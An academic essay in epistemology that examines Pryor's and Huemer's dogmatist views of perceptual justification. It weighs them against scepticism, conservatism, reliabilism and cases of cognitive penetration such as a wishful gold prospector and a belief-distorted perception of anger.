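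Plausible examples of basic propositions are that there is a light ahead, that there is something wet and noisy ahead (when you stand on a beach with your eyes closed), and that there is something solid here (when you press against a wall). The proposition that there is a policeman ahead is not basic. You seem to see a policeman partly because you seem to see a figure in a blue coat, and partly because you know how people in your society dress. Similarly, you might say you could see from a student's face that he had passed an exam, although your visual experience represents only his expression. Even if you are not aware of any inference, these propositions are not basic, because your justification for them draws on more than the experience.

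Perceptually basic propositions are about the observable properties of objects, such as colour and solidity, not the character of your experience. Which propositions are basic may vary from person to person, and training may add to them. Pryor thinks, for example, that someone could learn to have visual experiences for which "that painting is expressionist" is a basic proposition.

He also leaves open whether "There is a hand" is basic. He says psychologists will have to find out whether our experiences represent complete hands or only flesh-coloured surfaces of a certain shape facing us. Either answer would be a problem for the sceptic, because SPJ is meant to apply to every perceptual belief about the world, including beliefs about surfaces. But the second answer would complicate the reply. A handless brain in a vat could have a flesh-coloured surface in front of it, so a belief about the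 surface does not conflict with the BIV hypothesis as a belief about hands does. To get from the surface to the hand, you would need background information about what hands look like. That information would presumably come from memory, which Huemer's principle covers but Pryor's does not.

### The charge that all observation is theory-laden

Many philosophers would object that no perceptual belief has immediate justification, because all observation is "theory-laden", in that what we observe always depends in part on what we already believe. Pryor replies that this slogan has several meanings, only one of which conflicts with his view.

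There is evidence that beliefs cause differences in experience. If you believe that the thing you are looking at is a carrot, it is likely to look more orange to you than it otherwise would. But sunglasses also affect how things look, and nobody thinks that a person's justification for perceptual beliefs comes partly from their sunglasses. Pryor asks what an experience justifies you in believing once you have it, not how you came to have it. He accepts that two people with different background beliefs might get different experiences from the same stimulus, and so have justification for incompatible beliefs. The same could happen if they had different eyes. The comparison with sunglasses shows that causing an experience is not the same as supporting a belief. It is less clear that the comparison settles what to say when a belief helps to produce the experience that then seems to confirm it,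 and later critics have concentrated on such cases.

The slogan may also mean that background beliefs can defeat what experience supports, as a belief about red lamps can. Pryor agrees, since he claims only that experience gives prima facie justification. On a third reading, the slogan means that we need a theory to have the concepts we use to describe what we see, which is the earlier point about solidity.

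On the reading that does conflict with dogmatism, experience cannot give even prima facie justification without support from a background theory. Pryor argues that the usual evidence for theory-ladenness supports one of the other readings and so gives no reason to accept this one, but he does not refute it. Anyone who holds it needs a separate argument, and conservatives think they have one. In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) argues that its appearing to you that P justifies you in believing P only if you have *independent* justification for denying the sceptical alternatives. For the dogmatist, as White describes the position, you need only *lack* reason to suspect that those alternatives are true.

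### What happens to SPJ

Pryor can grant the sceptic's other premises because his target is SPJ, the demand for antecedent justification. If perceptual justification is immediate, it does not rest on antecedent justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis, and the most natural reason for accepting SPJ is gone.

Pryor's definitions also prevent the sceptic from granting that experience gives prima facie justification and then claiming that philosophical argument defeats it. He counts as defeaters only the ordinary evidence that scientists and people in the street use, and a general argument about demons is not evidence that a demon exists. If the sceptic's argument were sound, it would show that we never had any perceptual justification to defeat. Pryor admits that his usage is partly stipulated, so it cannot refute the sceptic, but it does make clear that the sceptic has to attack the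 claim of immediacy itself.

In the main text Pryor writes that if dogmatism is correct, SPJ is false. In a note he qualifies this, saying that immediacy does not strictly entail that SPJ is false, because you might still need antecedent justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis even if it doesn't support your perceptual beliefs. Similarly, your justification about the table may require the beliefs you need in order to have the concept of solidity, even if those beliefs don't support it. But we can see why you need that concept, whereas the need for antecedent justification against the demon hypothesis would be unexplained. So dogmatism removes the best-known reason for believing SPJ, and the sceptic needs to find another.

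Leite (2008), in *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, looks for one in what it takes to hold a belief responsibly. Suppose you conclude that your headache will soon lift because you have just taken an ibuprofen. Someone asks whether human bodies might be such that ibuprofen never relieves pain. You reply that you have no opinion about that, but that your headache will still lift soon because you took an ibuprofen. Something is clearly wrong with this reply. Leite proposes that when you consciously base a belief on some ground and consider a condition that you think would stop the ground from supporting the belief at all, your belief is doxastically justified only if you also justifiably believe that the condition does not obtain. He thinks that being deceived by a demon is such a condition for beliefs based on experience.

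Leite's requirement is compatible with immediacy, since it concerns how a reflective adult may hold a belief, not what supports the belief. It also does not lead to scepticism by itself, because it leaves open where your justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis comes from. But a sceptic can add that this justification must be independent of perception. The result is a new sceptical argument against doxastic justification, and you cannot answer it just by claiming that experience gives immediate support.

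A dogmatist can dispute the comparison with ibuprofen. Having taken a pill supports a conclusion about your headache only given background information about what the pill does, and dogmatists deny that experience needs such information to support beliefs. Leite also assumes that a ground must be reliably connected with the truth, whereas Pryor believes that experience gives prima facie justification however unreliable it is, even to a demon's victim. Leite thinks we can criticise the person with the headache without assuming that grounds must be reliable, and he is probably right about that case. Even if the comparison holds, nobody has to accept the sceptic's addition, that a reflective person's justification for believing that no demon is deceiving them must be independent of their other beliefs about the world. Leite points out that one can consistently deny this while accepting that the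 person needs a justified belief that there is no such demon.

### Fallible grounds and the believer's point of view

Two further objections concern the fallibility of the reasons that seemings give. Neta (2004), in *Perceptual Evidence and the New Dogmatism*, finds three theses in Pryor's position: our perceptual justification is always defeasible, it is sometimes enough for knowledge, and we have it just by having an experience. The first two together imply that we can have knowledge based on defeasible justification. Neta argues that this leads to paradox, because it belongs to a set of individually plausible statements that cannot all be true.

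Fallibilists face a well-known difficulty. It sounds wrong to say, "I know that there is a hand here, but there may not be one." Yet fallibilists seem committed to saying something like this, because they accept that their grounds for believing that there is a hand do not guarantee that there is one. The usual answer is that "there may not be one" suggests that, for all you know, there is no hand. A fallibilist who knows that there is a hand denies this, and admits only that someone *could* have the same grounds and be wrong.

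Whatever the best solution is, the difficulty is not special to dogmatism. The conflict between knowledge and defeasible grounds arises from the first two theses, which almost everyone who believes in perceptual knowledge accepts. Neta notes that Pryor shares these widespread assumptions and does not argue for them. The third thesis, the distinctively dogmatist one, plays no part in the conflict. Someone convinced by Neta could give up the claim about knowledge and still hold that experience gives immediate justification for belief, which is what the reply to SPJ requires.

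Haddock (2018), in *A Dilemma for Dogmatism*, challenges that thesis by asking whose description "it perceptually seems as if P" is. It may be the believer's own, something she could cite to justify her belief. Haddock argues that she will then see that everything she has to go on is consistent with P's being false, and she will be unable to understand how it could justify her in believing P. It may instead be a theorist's description, which makes her belief intelligible from outside. In that case dogmatism may be true, but it does not address scepticism, because the sceptical problem arises for a person who reflects on what she has to go on and asks whether it is good enough.

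The first half of the dilemma assumes that a ground cannot justify a belief if it is consistent with the belief being false. Fallibilists reject this for every kind of ground, including a friend's word that it is raining. Haddock would need to explain why seemings are worse than testimony at justifying beliefs.

The second half is harder to answer. Pryor can say that Haddock has left out a possibility. An experience as of hands is part of the believer's own conscious life, not merely a theorist's description of her, and it can justify her belief without being a premise she cites. If someone asks what justifies her belief, she will probably say, "I can simply see that there are hands." Pryor takes her to be reporting what justifies her belief, not arguing for it. But Haddock's sceptic is addressing someone who has stepped back from her experience and wants to know whether to trust it. Telling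 her that she has justification whether or not she can see why doesn't help her much.

Pryor thinks this person can reason that she is having an experience as of hands, that such an experience gives her justification for believing that there are hands, and that there are therefore hands. He thinks an ordinary person is not entitled to this argument, because its middle step is a philosophical claim that few people have had reason to consider. But someone who has studied the case for dogmatism and found it convincing may use it. Her confidence on reflection can then be no better supported than that case.

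## Arguments that seemings give reasons

Almost everyone who rejects scepticism agrees that you have more reason to believe there are hands in front of you when you are looking at them than when your eyes are shut. Conservatives can accept this, and so can reliabilists, who think justified beliefs are those that come from reliable methods. A dogmatist must also show that the experience gives you the reason *by itself*.

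### The natural view

Pryor's own argument is short:

1. It is intuitively very natural to think that an experience as of hands justifies you in believing that there are hands, and that you need no further premises.
2. In philosophy, we should keep what it is natural to say until objections force us to give it up.
3. The known objections do not force us to give this up.
4. So we should accept that such experiences immediately justify such beliefs.

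Pryor points out that only the account of perceptual justification is dogmatist, not this argument for it. He defends the account in the usual philosophical way, without appealing to the reliability of our senses. Most of his work goes into line 3, where he answers the objections about fallibility and theory-laden observation.

A sceptic will reject line 1. Pryor's argument would therefore fail if he were trying to refute the sceptic from premises the sceptic grants, but his project is the modest one. The sceptical argument worries us only because we find its premises plausible, and SPJ, the demand for antecedent justification, is also supported by nothing better than its plausibility. So Pryor may set one intuition against another without begging the question. But his argument gives someone who finds SPJ more obvious than line 1 no reason to change sides.

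A more serious problem is that the intuition may support only something weaker than line 1. In *The Limits of Experience*, Kriegel describes a case he calls Dark Room. You wake from a nap in an unfamiliar, pitch-dark room, and a voice asks whether you believe that there is a laptop there. You ought to suspend judgement. Then the lights come on, you have a vivid experience as of a laptop right in front of you, and the voice asks again. Now you ought to believe that there is a laptop there, and it would be oddly cautious to keep suspending judgement. Kriegel thinks this much is clear, but that we have no clear intuition about which feature of your new situation makes belief the right attitude.

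Pryor's gas gauge example supports the same conclusion. A driver's justification depends on what she knows about gauges, even if she isn't aware of any reasoning. So noticing no reasoning when we look at our hands does not show that our justification depends only on the experience.

Dogmatists can reply that, as Moretti notes, we often credit small children with reasons for their beliefs, although small children could not think that their faculties are reliable. This is good evidence against any view on which a perceiver must *believe* her senses are reliable. It is weaker evidence against conservatism, because a child could have the entitlement Wright describes without thinking about it.

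### Phenomenal force

Pryor also wants to explain why experience justifies belief, and in a note he rejects two explanations. The first appeals to the irresistibility of perceptual beliefs. If P is the only thing you can believe, and you ought to believe only what you can, then you ought to believe P. The second is that it is part of our concept of justification, or of our perceptual concepts, that certain kinds of experience count as good reasons. He prefers to appeal to the *phenomenal force* of experience. Experience presents a proposition so that it "feels as if" you could tell that the proposition is true just by having it presented that way.

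Imagination lacks this force. You can imagine that your phone is ringing without feeling that you are finding out that it is. Moretti adds that belief lacks it too, since you can believe the result of a calculation even if it doesn't feel true to you. If seeing a laptop justifies a belief that visualising one does not, and if the two differ in phenomenal force, then the force seems to be the source of the justification. Smithies makes a similar argument in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, using the term "presentational force". He also argues that the difference cannot lie in what the experience represents. You could imagine, or merely judge, that a tomato actually exists here and now, and neither state would have the force of seeing one.

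Some critics complain that nobody explains phenomenal force except by metaphor and example. Moretti answers that nobody has a complete analysis of knowledge either, yet we still talk about it intelligently. That seems fair, though people who rely on phenomenal force disagree about which mental states have it. Huemer attributes it to intuition and introspection, whereas Smithies attributes it only to perceptual experiences and perceptual memories. Both agree that perception has it, which is the case that matters for the reply to the sceptic.

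Kriegel accepts that experiences come with a feeling of being able to tell that something is true, but asks why that feeling should indicate truth. Suppose a basketball player has no evidence that she is the best player on the court tonight, but believing it makes her play better. Her belief may be practically justified, but it isn't *epistemically* justified, because nothing suggests that it is likely to be true. It seems to Kriegel that dogmatists leave out what makes justification epistemic if they say that experience justifies purely because of how it feels, whether or not that feeling is connected with truth.

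He illustrates the point with a parable. Every few days Jimmy gets an anonymous letter stating something he knows nothing about, for instance that Tasmania has 73 species of beetle. Jimmy believes each letter. His beliefs are unjustified because he has no reason to think that such letters tend to be true. They would still be unjustified if he held them only until contrary evidence turned up, or if the letters were more emphatic.

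Kriegel concludes that perceptual justification comes from both the experience and a justified background belief that going by such experiences tends to lead to true beliefs. He thinks adults have good grounds for this belief. When you want your laptop and act on an experience as of it, you usually end up using your laptop, which would be a miracle if beliefs formed in that way were mostly false. The background belief is so deep-seated that we overlook what it contributes, which is why dogmatism appeals to us. But if Kriegel is right, perceptual justification is not immediate.

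He also considers a compromise, on which justification requires both the experience and the absence of reasons to doubt it. He replies that if you don't have to be aware that such reasons are absent, the added condition does nothing to connect the experience with truth. If you must justifiably believe that they are absent, your justification is again not immediate.

Jimmy's letters do not make anything appear to him, so the parable leaves out the feature that dogmatists rely on. Kriegel acknowledges this and looks for a case in which something does appear to a person, but the person has less reason to trust appearances of that kind. He suggests moral emotion. Indignation at a dean who has taken a post away from the philosophy department may present the dean as unjust, much as vision presents a laptop as being there. Yet few people want to say that indignation by itself justifies the belief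 that the dean is unjust. Kriegel explains that we have weaker grounds for thinking such emotions are reliable.

Dogmatists can explain the example differently. We all know that anger and self-interest distort people's judgement, so we have a standing defeater for much of what seems true to us when we are indignant. The example does not show whether we have reason to distrust such seemings or merely lack reason to trust them.

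The two-factor view does not yet explain how justification gets started. You find out that you are using your laptop by seeing it and feeling the keys. If those experiences justify nothing without a background belief that they are reliable, your record of success cannot be what first justified that belief. Kriegel admits that he still needs to explain this, and he has in mind an account that involves direct acquaintance with the facts that make our most basic beliefs true. Without such an account, a sceptic could use the two-factor view to defend SPJ.

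None of this answers Kriegel's question. BonJour raised a similar question about phenomenal conservatism, and Huemer (2007) replies in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*. Huemer argues that if BonJour means that the *believer* needs a reason to think that her seemings are likely to be true, he begs the question against the view that seemings justify without further reasons. BonJour says much the same in defence of intuition. If BonJour only wants some reason to think that most of what seems true is true, Huemer replies that this itself seems true when he thinks of examples, such as a table that seems to be here and is. This uses the principle to support itself, but Huemer argues that we have no reason to expect even the correct theory of justification to do better. He may be right that believers need no such reason. But Kriegel also asks the theorist to explain why appearances favour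 belief and imaginings do not, and the theorist still owes that explanation even if the believer can do without it.

Vahid (2023), in *Dogmatism and perceptual justification*, defends dogmatism but agrees that dogmatists lack a theoretical framework that would show why experience has the role they give it. He says they rely on the phenomenal character of experience and on plausible examples. He first criticises a popular proposal that divides perceptual experience into a sensory part and a seeming. (On that proposal, when you see a phone directory on a desk, you have a visual image of two rectangular shapes and a seeming that the directory is on the desk.) For his own framework, he takes the mechanism by which we come to *possess* reasons and adapts it to cases where perception functions as a reason.

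The idea of possession does address the gap between there being a reason and your having it. A wet street is a reason to think that it has rained, but you don't have that reason until you are aware of the street. If experience is one way of coming to have reasons, it is less mysterious that you could have them without first forming a belief about your own reliability. A dogmatist who accepts this still has to say what reason a BIV comes to possess, since it has the experience of a hand but there is no hand.

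### Huemer's self-defeat argument

Huemer's best-known argument would make it unnecessary to explain why seemings justify, because it aims to show that nobody can consistently do without them. It concerns phenomenal conservatism, which covers seemings of every kind. With Moretti's reconstruction slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Apart from irrelevant exceptions such as self-deception and leaps of faith, all our beliefs are based on how things seem to us.
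2. A belief is doxastically justified only if it is based on something that gives propositional justification for it.
3. So if seemings never give justification, no belief is justified.
4. If phenomenal conservatism is false, seemings never give justification.
5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified, including the belief that it is false.

If we add that at least one belief is justified to some extent, which Huemer calls the least we could assume in any discussion, it follows that phenomenal conservatism is true. The charge of self-defeat is that the denial of phenomenal conservatism cannot be both true and justified. A critic could still be justified in denying phenomenal conservatism if it is *true*. *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010), a blog post, points out that if a rival theory seems right to her and nothing defeats this seeming, then Huemer's own principle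 gives her justification for the rival.

Line 2 is fairly safe, since a belief held on a whim is unjustified even if the believer also has good grounds for it.

Line 1 is an empirical claim. Huemer's example is his belief that there is a white cat on the couch. He agrees that the cat helps to cause this belief, but only by causing it to appear to him that there is a cat. If things had appeared exactly the same to him with no cat there, he would have believed the same thing. From this he infers that the belief is based on the appearance.

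Some philosophers object that we infer many of our beliefs from others, so a detective's belief that the suspect is guilty need not rest on a seeming that the suspect is guilty. Huemer reasonably answers, in his article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such a belief may rest on ultimate premises that seem correct. The perceptual case is less secure than it looks. Lyons, in *Two dogmas of empirical justification*, denies that there is good reason to think perceptual beliefs are based on experiences or justified by them. Huemer's test with the cat does not rule this out. If unconscious visual processing produced both the experience and the belief, the same experience would normally come with the same belief, even if the belief was not based on the experience.

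Line 4 is more doubtful. Someone can reject phenomenal conservatism and still think that *some* seemings justify beliefs, or that seemings do so under certain conditions. The blog post suggests that they justify unless their content is objectively crazy. On this view, if it seems to you that 2 + 2 = 4, and equally strongly to someone else that 2 + 2 = 99, only you have justification. Critics also propose conditions to deal with seemings that have bad causes. On such views, phenomenal conservatism is false but many beliefs are justified, and these can include the critic's own.

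Huemer replies by supposing that a seeming justifies only when some further condition holds, and that you would have believed the same thing whether or not it held. Then you believe because of the seeming alone, which on the restricted view is not a source of justification. So by line 2 your belief is unjustified, even if the condition holds. He applies this argument to BonJour, who holds that an intuition justifies only if the proposition strikes you as *necessarily* true. Huemer says people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and that they would believe it even if they had no concept of necessity.

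But a condition can matter to justification without being part of what a belief is based on. According to phenomenal conservatism, a seeming gives you justification "in the absence of defeaters", and Huemer does not require you to base your beliefs on that absence. A comment on the blog post makes this point, and Peter Markie has pressed a similar objection about background conditions in print. If the absence of defeaters can stay in the background, it is hard to see why sanity of content or reliability could not. Huemer could reply that defeaters merely interfere with justification the seeming provides unaided, whereas the other conditions would contribute to that justification. That may be so, but the reply assumes that the seeming provides justification unaided, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

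Even apart from this, the argument would give Pryor little support. Someone who trusts intuition but not the senses can use intuition to deny dogmatism about *perception*, with no apparent self-defeat. Huemer rightly objects to theories that make an arbitrary exception for themselves, such as the thesis that no appearance justifies its content except the appearance that this very thesis is true. He also argues at length that no relevant difference separates perception from intuition and introspection. If he is right, his comparison of these sources supports perceptual justification, and the charge of self-defeat adds little. Moretti, who accepts phenomenal conservatism, calls the self-defeat argument "quite shaky" and reports that other phenomenal conservatives have distanced themselves from it.

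### The duplicate in the vat

Dogmatists can also use the sceptic's brain-in-a-vat scenario to support their own view. Kriegel presents one such argument from Smithies, who adapted Stewart Cohen's "new evil demon" argument of 1984. Suppose that your brain has been in a vat for twenty years without your noticing. One day you have the experience of waking in a dark room, hearing the voice, and then seeing a laptop when the lights come on.

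1. The brain now has as much justification for believing that there is a laptop in front of it as you would have in a real room.
2. The brain's way of forming beliefs about laptops is completely unreliable, so reliability is not what justifies it.
3. Whatever justifies the brain in believing this also justifies you.
4. So reliability is not what justifies you, and the experience, which you share with the brain, is the obvious candidate.

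A reliabilist can deny line 1 outright. Alvin Goldman holds that the beliefs of a demon's victim are unjustified in a strong sense, which he ties to reliability, but justified in a weaker sense. The intuition in line 1 might then concern only the weak sense, namely that the brain is doing as well as anyone could in its position. Kriegel thinks the reasonableness of this reply depends on what we want from the notion of justification. If justification concerns the grounds available from the believer's own point of view, as it does for Pryor, line 1 is hard to deny, and Goldman's strong sense is a separate topic.

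Huemer argues that reliabilists face a worse problem. We believe what we do because of how things appear to us, just as the brain does. Our beliefs are therefore not based on our reliability, and he concludes that reliabilists must count them as unjustified too. Reliabilists can again appeal to background conditions, replying that our beliefs are based on our experiences and that reliability makes those experiences a good basis for them.

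Refuting reliabilism isn't enough to establish dogmatism. Line 4 considers only the experience you share with the brain, but the brain also shares your background beliefs. Whenever it has wanted its laptop, it has seemed to find it and use it, so Kriegel thinks that its belief in the reliability of its experiences is justified, although false. He can therefore accept the first three lines and explain them with his two factors. A conservative can likewise say that the brain has the same entitlement as you to reject sceptical hypotheses. To exclude these explanations, we would have to imagine a brain that came into existence a moment ago, with an experience as of a laptop but no background beliefs or entitlements, and few people will have a firm intuition about such a case.

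Matthew McGrath gives an argument, which Moretti endorses, that doesn't rely on the brain-in-a-vat case. Suppose it seems to you that P, and you have no evidence that P is false or that the seeming is unreliable. You could disbelieve P, suspend judgement or believe it. Disbelief would be unreasonable without evidence against P. Suspending judgement also seems wrong, because it seems to you that P, so the remaining option is to believe it.

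Chris Tucker objects that belief may be "reasonable" here only in the sense of fitting your other attitudes. If you believe Q for no good reason, you are committed to believing Q-or-R, but this gives you no justification for believing it. Moretti replies that the two kinds of reasonableness respond differently to new evidence. If you learn that Q has only a fifty per cent chance of being true and keep believing it anyway, you are still committed to Q-or-R. If you learn that your *seeming* has only a fifty per cent chance of being accurate, it stops being reasonable to believe P, even though things still seem the same. So the reasonableness in McGrath's case behaves like justification. This is a good answer to Tucker, but conservatives have a different objection. They think suspending judgement is unreasonable only because we ordinarily have independent justification for rejecting sceptical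 hypotheses, and McGrath does not say whether you have it in his case.

Huemer's *Evidence Is Seemings*, a recent restatement based on his contributions to a 2024 volume of debates, makes the stronger claim that all justification derives from seemings. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, his opponent in the debate, objects that you can be justified in a belief you have retained long after forgetting how you learned it, without relying on any seeming. Huemer replies that you need evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep it. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that seemings aren't necessary for justification, and the seeming principle is only that they are enough for it. Smithies accepts that they are enough for some justification but rejects Huemer's stronger claim.

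The restatement also has an argument against every kind of externalism, the view that justification can depend on factors outside the mind. Suppose justification depends partly on some factor E that is independent of how things seem. Then P and Q could seem alike to you in every relevant respect, equally correct and equally reliable, while only P had E. You should then believe P and not Q. But if you did, you would have to say that the two seem equally good to you and that you believe only one of them "for no apparent reason", which does not sound like a rational state of mind.

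An externalist need not recommend that state of mind. If you cannot tell the two apart, you will probably believe both, and you will not be able to notice that one of your beliefs is unjustified. The blog post's remark that "one can be irrational without realizing it" expresses the same attitude. Internalists will find this unsatisfying, and for Pryor's purposes we can side with them. If we do, the argument shows that two propositions cannot differ in justification unless they differ in how they seem. A conservative who thinks that everyone has the same entitlement to trust their senses can agree, and can still deny that the seeming justifies the belief by itself.

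## Seemings with bad causes

The seeming principle applies to every seeming, whatever its cause, so a single person who has a seeming but no reason would refute it. Critics think they have found such people among those whose wishes and beliefs change how things look to them.

### A wish for gold and an angry face

Chudnoff quotes a case from Peter Markie in which two prospectors look at a gold nugget in a pan. It seems to be gold to the expert because he has learned to identify gold on sight. The novice has no such skill, but he wants to find gold so much that the nugget seems to be gold to him too. If every seeming gives prima facie justification, both are prima facie justified in believing that the nugget is gold. Markie finds this hard to accept, because wishing should not justify the novice's belief the way training justifies the expert's.

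In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, Siegel (2011) describes a case in which Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. Given what she knows, she ought to suspend judgement. When she next sees Jack, he looks angry to her only because she believes he is. She takes the experience at face value and concludes that she was right.

Both are cases of *cognitive penetration*, in which a belief, desire or mood changes what a person's experience represents while the things they look at, their attention and the viewing conditions stay the same. Jill's case would not count if she merely paid more attention to Jack's frown, or judged that he was angry without his looking angry to her. Penetration is not always harmful. An X-ray may look different to a trained radiologist, who sees a tumour where other people see only shadows.

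Psychologists have not settled whether cognitive penetration happens or, if it does, how often. Some evidence suggests that it does, such as a finding that people who know bananas are yellow see a grey banana as slightly yellow. The objection does not depend on the answer. Huemer holds that phenomenal conservatism is true in every possible world, so a case like Jill's would refute it even if the case were merely possible.

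Jill's unjustified belief produces an experience, which is then supposed to justify the belief. Siegel compares this to gossip in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, and he believes it, forgets who told him, and later repeats it to her. It would be silly for her to treat his report as much additional support. People look at things partly to check their beliefs against the world, but Jill's experience doesn't give her that check, because her belief produced it.

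A similar problem arises when the original belief is reasonable. Suppose Jack has left Jill an angry note, so she justifiably believes he is angry, and this belief would make him look angry to her whatever his expression. It is odd to say that seeing him gives her more evidence that he is angry, yet dogmatism seems to imply that it does.

Pryor has an easy answer to the prospector case. His principle covers only perceptually basic propositions, and "this pebble is gold" is no more basic than "this car is a Honda Accord", so the principle does not imply that either prospector has immediate justification. Whether it covers Jill depends on whether experience can represent anger in this basic way. But Siegel points out that the challenge also arises for simple properties such as colour and shape. Suppose you believe for no good reason that a grey object is orange, and your belief makes it look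 orange. "This is orange" is as good a candidate for a basic proposition as any, so dogmatism about perception has the problem too.

### Sunglasses and zaps

Pryor uses his comparison with sunglasses to argue that background beliefs can affect an experience without supplying any of the justification it gives. Siegel accepts this. Jill's belief that Jack is angry is not a premise on which her perceptual justification rests, so penetration does not make immediate justification mediate. But Pryor also says that how an experience arises and what it justifies are independent questions, and Jill's case casts doubt on this. A belief might weaken the justification an experience gives without being part of what that justification rests on.

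A dogmatist can defend the independence claim by appealing to experiences with stranger causes. Suppose a random zap to your brain gives you an experience as of a red cube. On the dogmatist's view, you now have a reason to believe that there is a red cube in front of you, even though no cube caused the experience. If an experience produced by accident can justify a belief, it is not obvious why an experience produced by a prior belief or a wish could not.

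Siegel replies that some penetrating states, unlike zaps, are under our rational control. She mentions a vain performer to whom neutral faces in the audience look approving. She also discusses early microscope users who believed that sperm cells contain embryos, some of whom claimed to see them there. If such a person believes the theory because he is confused about the evidence, or keeps believing it out of dogma, we hold him responsible for that, whereas nobody is responsible for a random zap.

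This explains some cases better than others. Wanting to find gold is not irrational, and the novice does not choose how his wish affects what he sees. Siegel also imagines a microscopist who knows there is no good evidence for the theory and only hopes it is true. She thinks it just as implausible that his experience could justify believing the theory, but it is hard to say what he has done wrong.

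The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* quotes Huemer's reply, which starts from the believer's point of view. In his example, you open a fridge and seem to see a box of eggs and a gun. Cognitive penetration causes you to seem to see the gun but not the eggs, and you have no way of knowing this. Huemer concludes, as in his general argument against externalism, that it would be irrational to believe in the eggs but not the gun, so you ought to accept both.

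A critic can again reply that you may be unjustified without being able to notice it. But this reply is hard to combine with Pryor's interest in the grounds available from the believer's point of view. Siegel considers two versions of Jill with the same experiences and other accessible states. One sees real anger in Jack's face, and the other sees anger because she already believed he was angry. If only accessible factors matter, they are equally justified. Siegel thinks the case challenges the view that only such factors matter, although in *3. Weakening the power of experience* she grants that it can seem plausible either way that Jill's experience gives her as much reason as it would have without her belief's influence.

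### Justified, but at fault

Tucker, in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, calls the wishful prospector Wishful Willy. In real life Willy would know that he cannot tell gold from fool's gold, and this would defeat his justification. The objection, however, is that he lacks even prima facie justification. Tucker is a dogmatist but admits that he sometimes shares this intuition. He and Huemer explain it by saying that the causal history of a seeming affects whether a belief based on it can be knowledge, not whether the belief is justified. Willy does not know that the pebble is gold because his belief is true only by luck.

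Markie answers by putting both prospectors in a world where a demon deceives them. Now neither knows anything about the pebble, but the novice still seems worse off than the expert. So the difference between them cannot just be one of knowledge.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tucker answers that the novice is to blame for his experience and the expert is not. He uses a character called Weirdo to show that a person can be blameworthy and still justified. Weirdo begs a demon to deceive him and to erase his memory of having asked, and the demon agrees. Weirdo is to blame for his deceptive experiences, but his beliefs about his surroundings seem as justified as those of any other victim. Huemer reports a related suggestion from Matthew Skene that critics may be mistaking a criticism of the person for a criticism of the belief.

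Weirdo's case shows that a person can be both blameworthy and justified, but not that people are responding to blame in Willy's case. It is hard to blame someone for an innocent wish whose effects he doesn't notice. Weirdo's case also doesn't refute Siegel. His request affects his experience only through a demon, so someone who objects to beliefs and wishes that shape experience from *within* the mind can agree that he is justified.

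A dogmatist could instead say that experience by itself only ever gives a little justification. It is more plausible that Jill gets a little support from seeing Jack than that she gets enough to make her belief reasonable. But Siegel points out that if the amount is the same in every case, it is also small when you look in the fridge and see the mustard. Most of your justification for believing the mustard is there would have to come from something else. That would also weaken the reply to the sceptic, which works only if experience by itself gives enough justification for belief. If the amount is smaller only when penetration has gone wrong, then an experience's causes affect how much justification it gives.

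### Rivals with the same problem

Tucker spends most of his paper arguing that dogmatism's rivals have the same difficulty. The most relevant rival here is Wright's kind of conservatism. Willy has the seeming that this view requires, and he is as entitled as anyone else to reject the hypothesis that he is a BIV. So a conservative of this kind must also say that Willy has prima facie justification for believing that the pebble is gold.

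The conservative might reply that the dogmatist's mistake is to let a wishful seeming justify a belief *on its own*. Tucker compares this with saying that a broken ankle prevents people from walking unless they have a crutch. The entitlement would have to be the crutch, making up for the effect of desire on the seeming. But conservatives think that every perceiver needs the entitlement, even an expert with perfect eyesight, so it does nothing to fix the particular problem that a wish causes. Siegel similarly points out that Wright's entitlement to believe that there is an external world doesn't help explain what is wrong with Jill's experience.

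Tucker thinks reliabilists are worse off. He imagines Fearful Freddy, who sometimes becomes irrationally terrified of snakes and then believes that he will soon meet one. A demon makes sure that he usually does. Freddy's terror alone produces the belief, without a seeming, but the process is reliable. A simple reliabilist therefore has to count the belief as justified. Reliabilists have proposed ways of ruling out such cases, and Tucker admits he has not shown that all of them must fail.

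Some theories avoid this problem. One holds that perceptual justification comes by inference from justified beliefs, in this case that the object seems to be gold and that such seemings are reliable. Willy may have both justified beliefs even if his seeming itself provides no justification, and the beliefs would then justify his conclusion. But, as Tucker notes, such theories notoriously struggle with scepticism.

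Tucker accepts that a problem many theories share may still be a problem. But his comparison with conservatism shows that cases like Willy's and Jill's give SPJ no support, because antecedent justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis would not help either of them.

### Narrowing what experience can justify

One way to revise the seeming principle is to limit it to perceptual experience, as Pryor does, which deals with the oddest counterexamples. Markie imagines someone looking at a walnut tree to whom it seems, because of a brain malfunction, that the tree was planted on 24 April 1914. Huemer accepts that this person would have some justification for believing it, but doubts that we can imagine the case well enough to trust our intuitions about it. A dogmatist about perception can avoid the issue, because a tree cannot simply look as if it was planted on a certain date. Robert Audi,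 whom Chudnoff quotes, gives another reason for the limit. If you can say only that P seems true when asked why you believe it, without connecting the seeming to a source such as perception, you have said nothing that supports your belief.

This limit does not weaken the reply to the sceptic, whose argument is about perceptual beliefs. You may be unable to tell exactly which propositions your experience basically represents, but one such proposition, for example that there is a light ahead, is enough to refute the claim that perception justifies no belief about the world.

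Chudnoff proposes a narrower limit, on which an experience gives immediate justification only for what it *presents*. An experience presents a proposition when it makes you seem to be in contact with what makes that proposition true. When you look at the nugget, you seem to be in visual contact with its shininess and yellow colour, but not with the atomic number that makes it gold. So the experience can immediately justify believing that the nugget is shiny and yellow, but to have justification for believing that it is gold, you also need background information, which the expert has and the novice lacks.

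According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chudnoff holds that if Jack's eyes and mouth still look neutral to Jill, her experience presents their neutral shape and merely represents him as angry, so it gives her no immediate justification for believing that he is angry. Philosophers who think that we can literally see anger in a face will disagree. But if Jill's belief changes how the eyes and mouth themselves look, her experience does present an angry expression, and Chudnoff accepts that it justifies her in believing that Jack's face expresses anger. The same goes for the grey object that looks orange. So Chudnoff's limit deals with the prospector case but not with every case of laundering.

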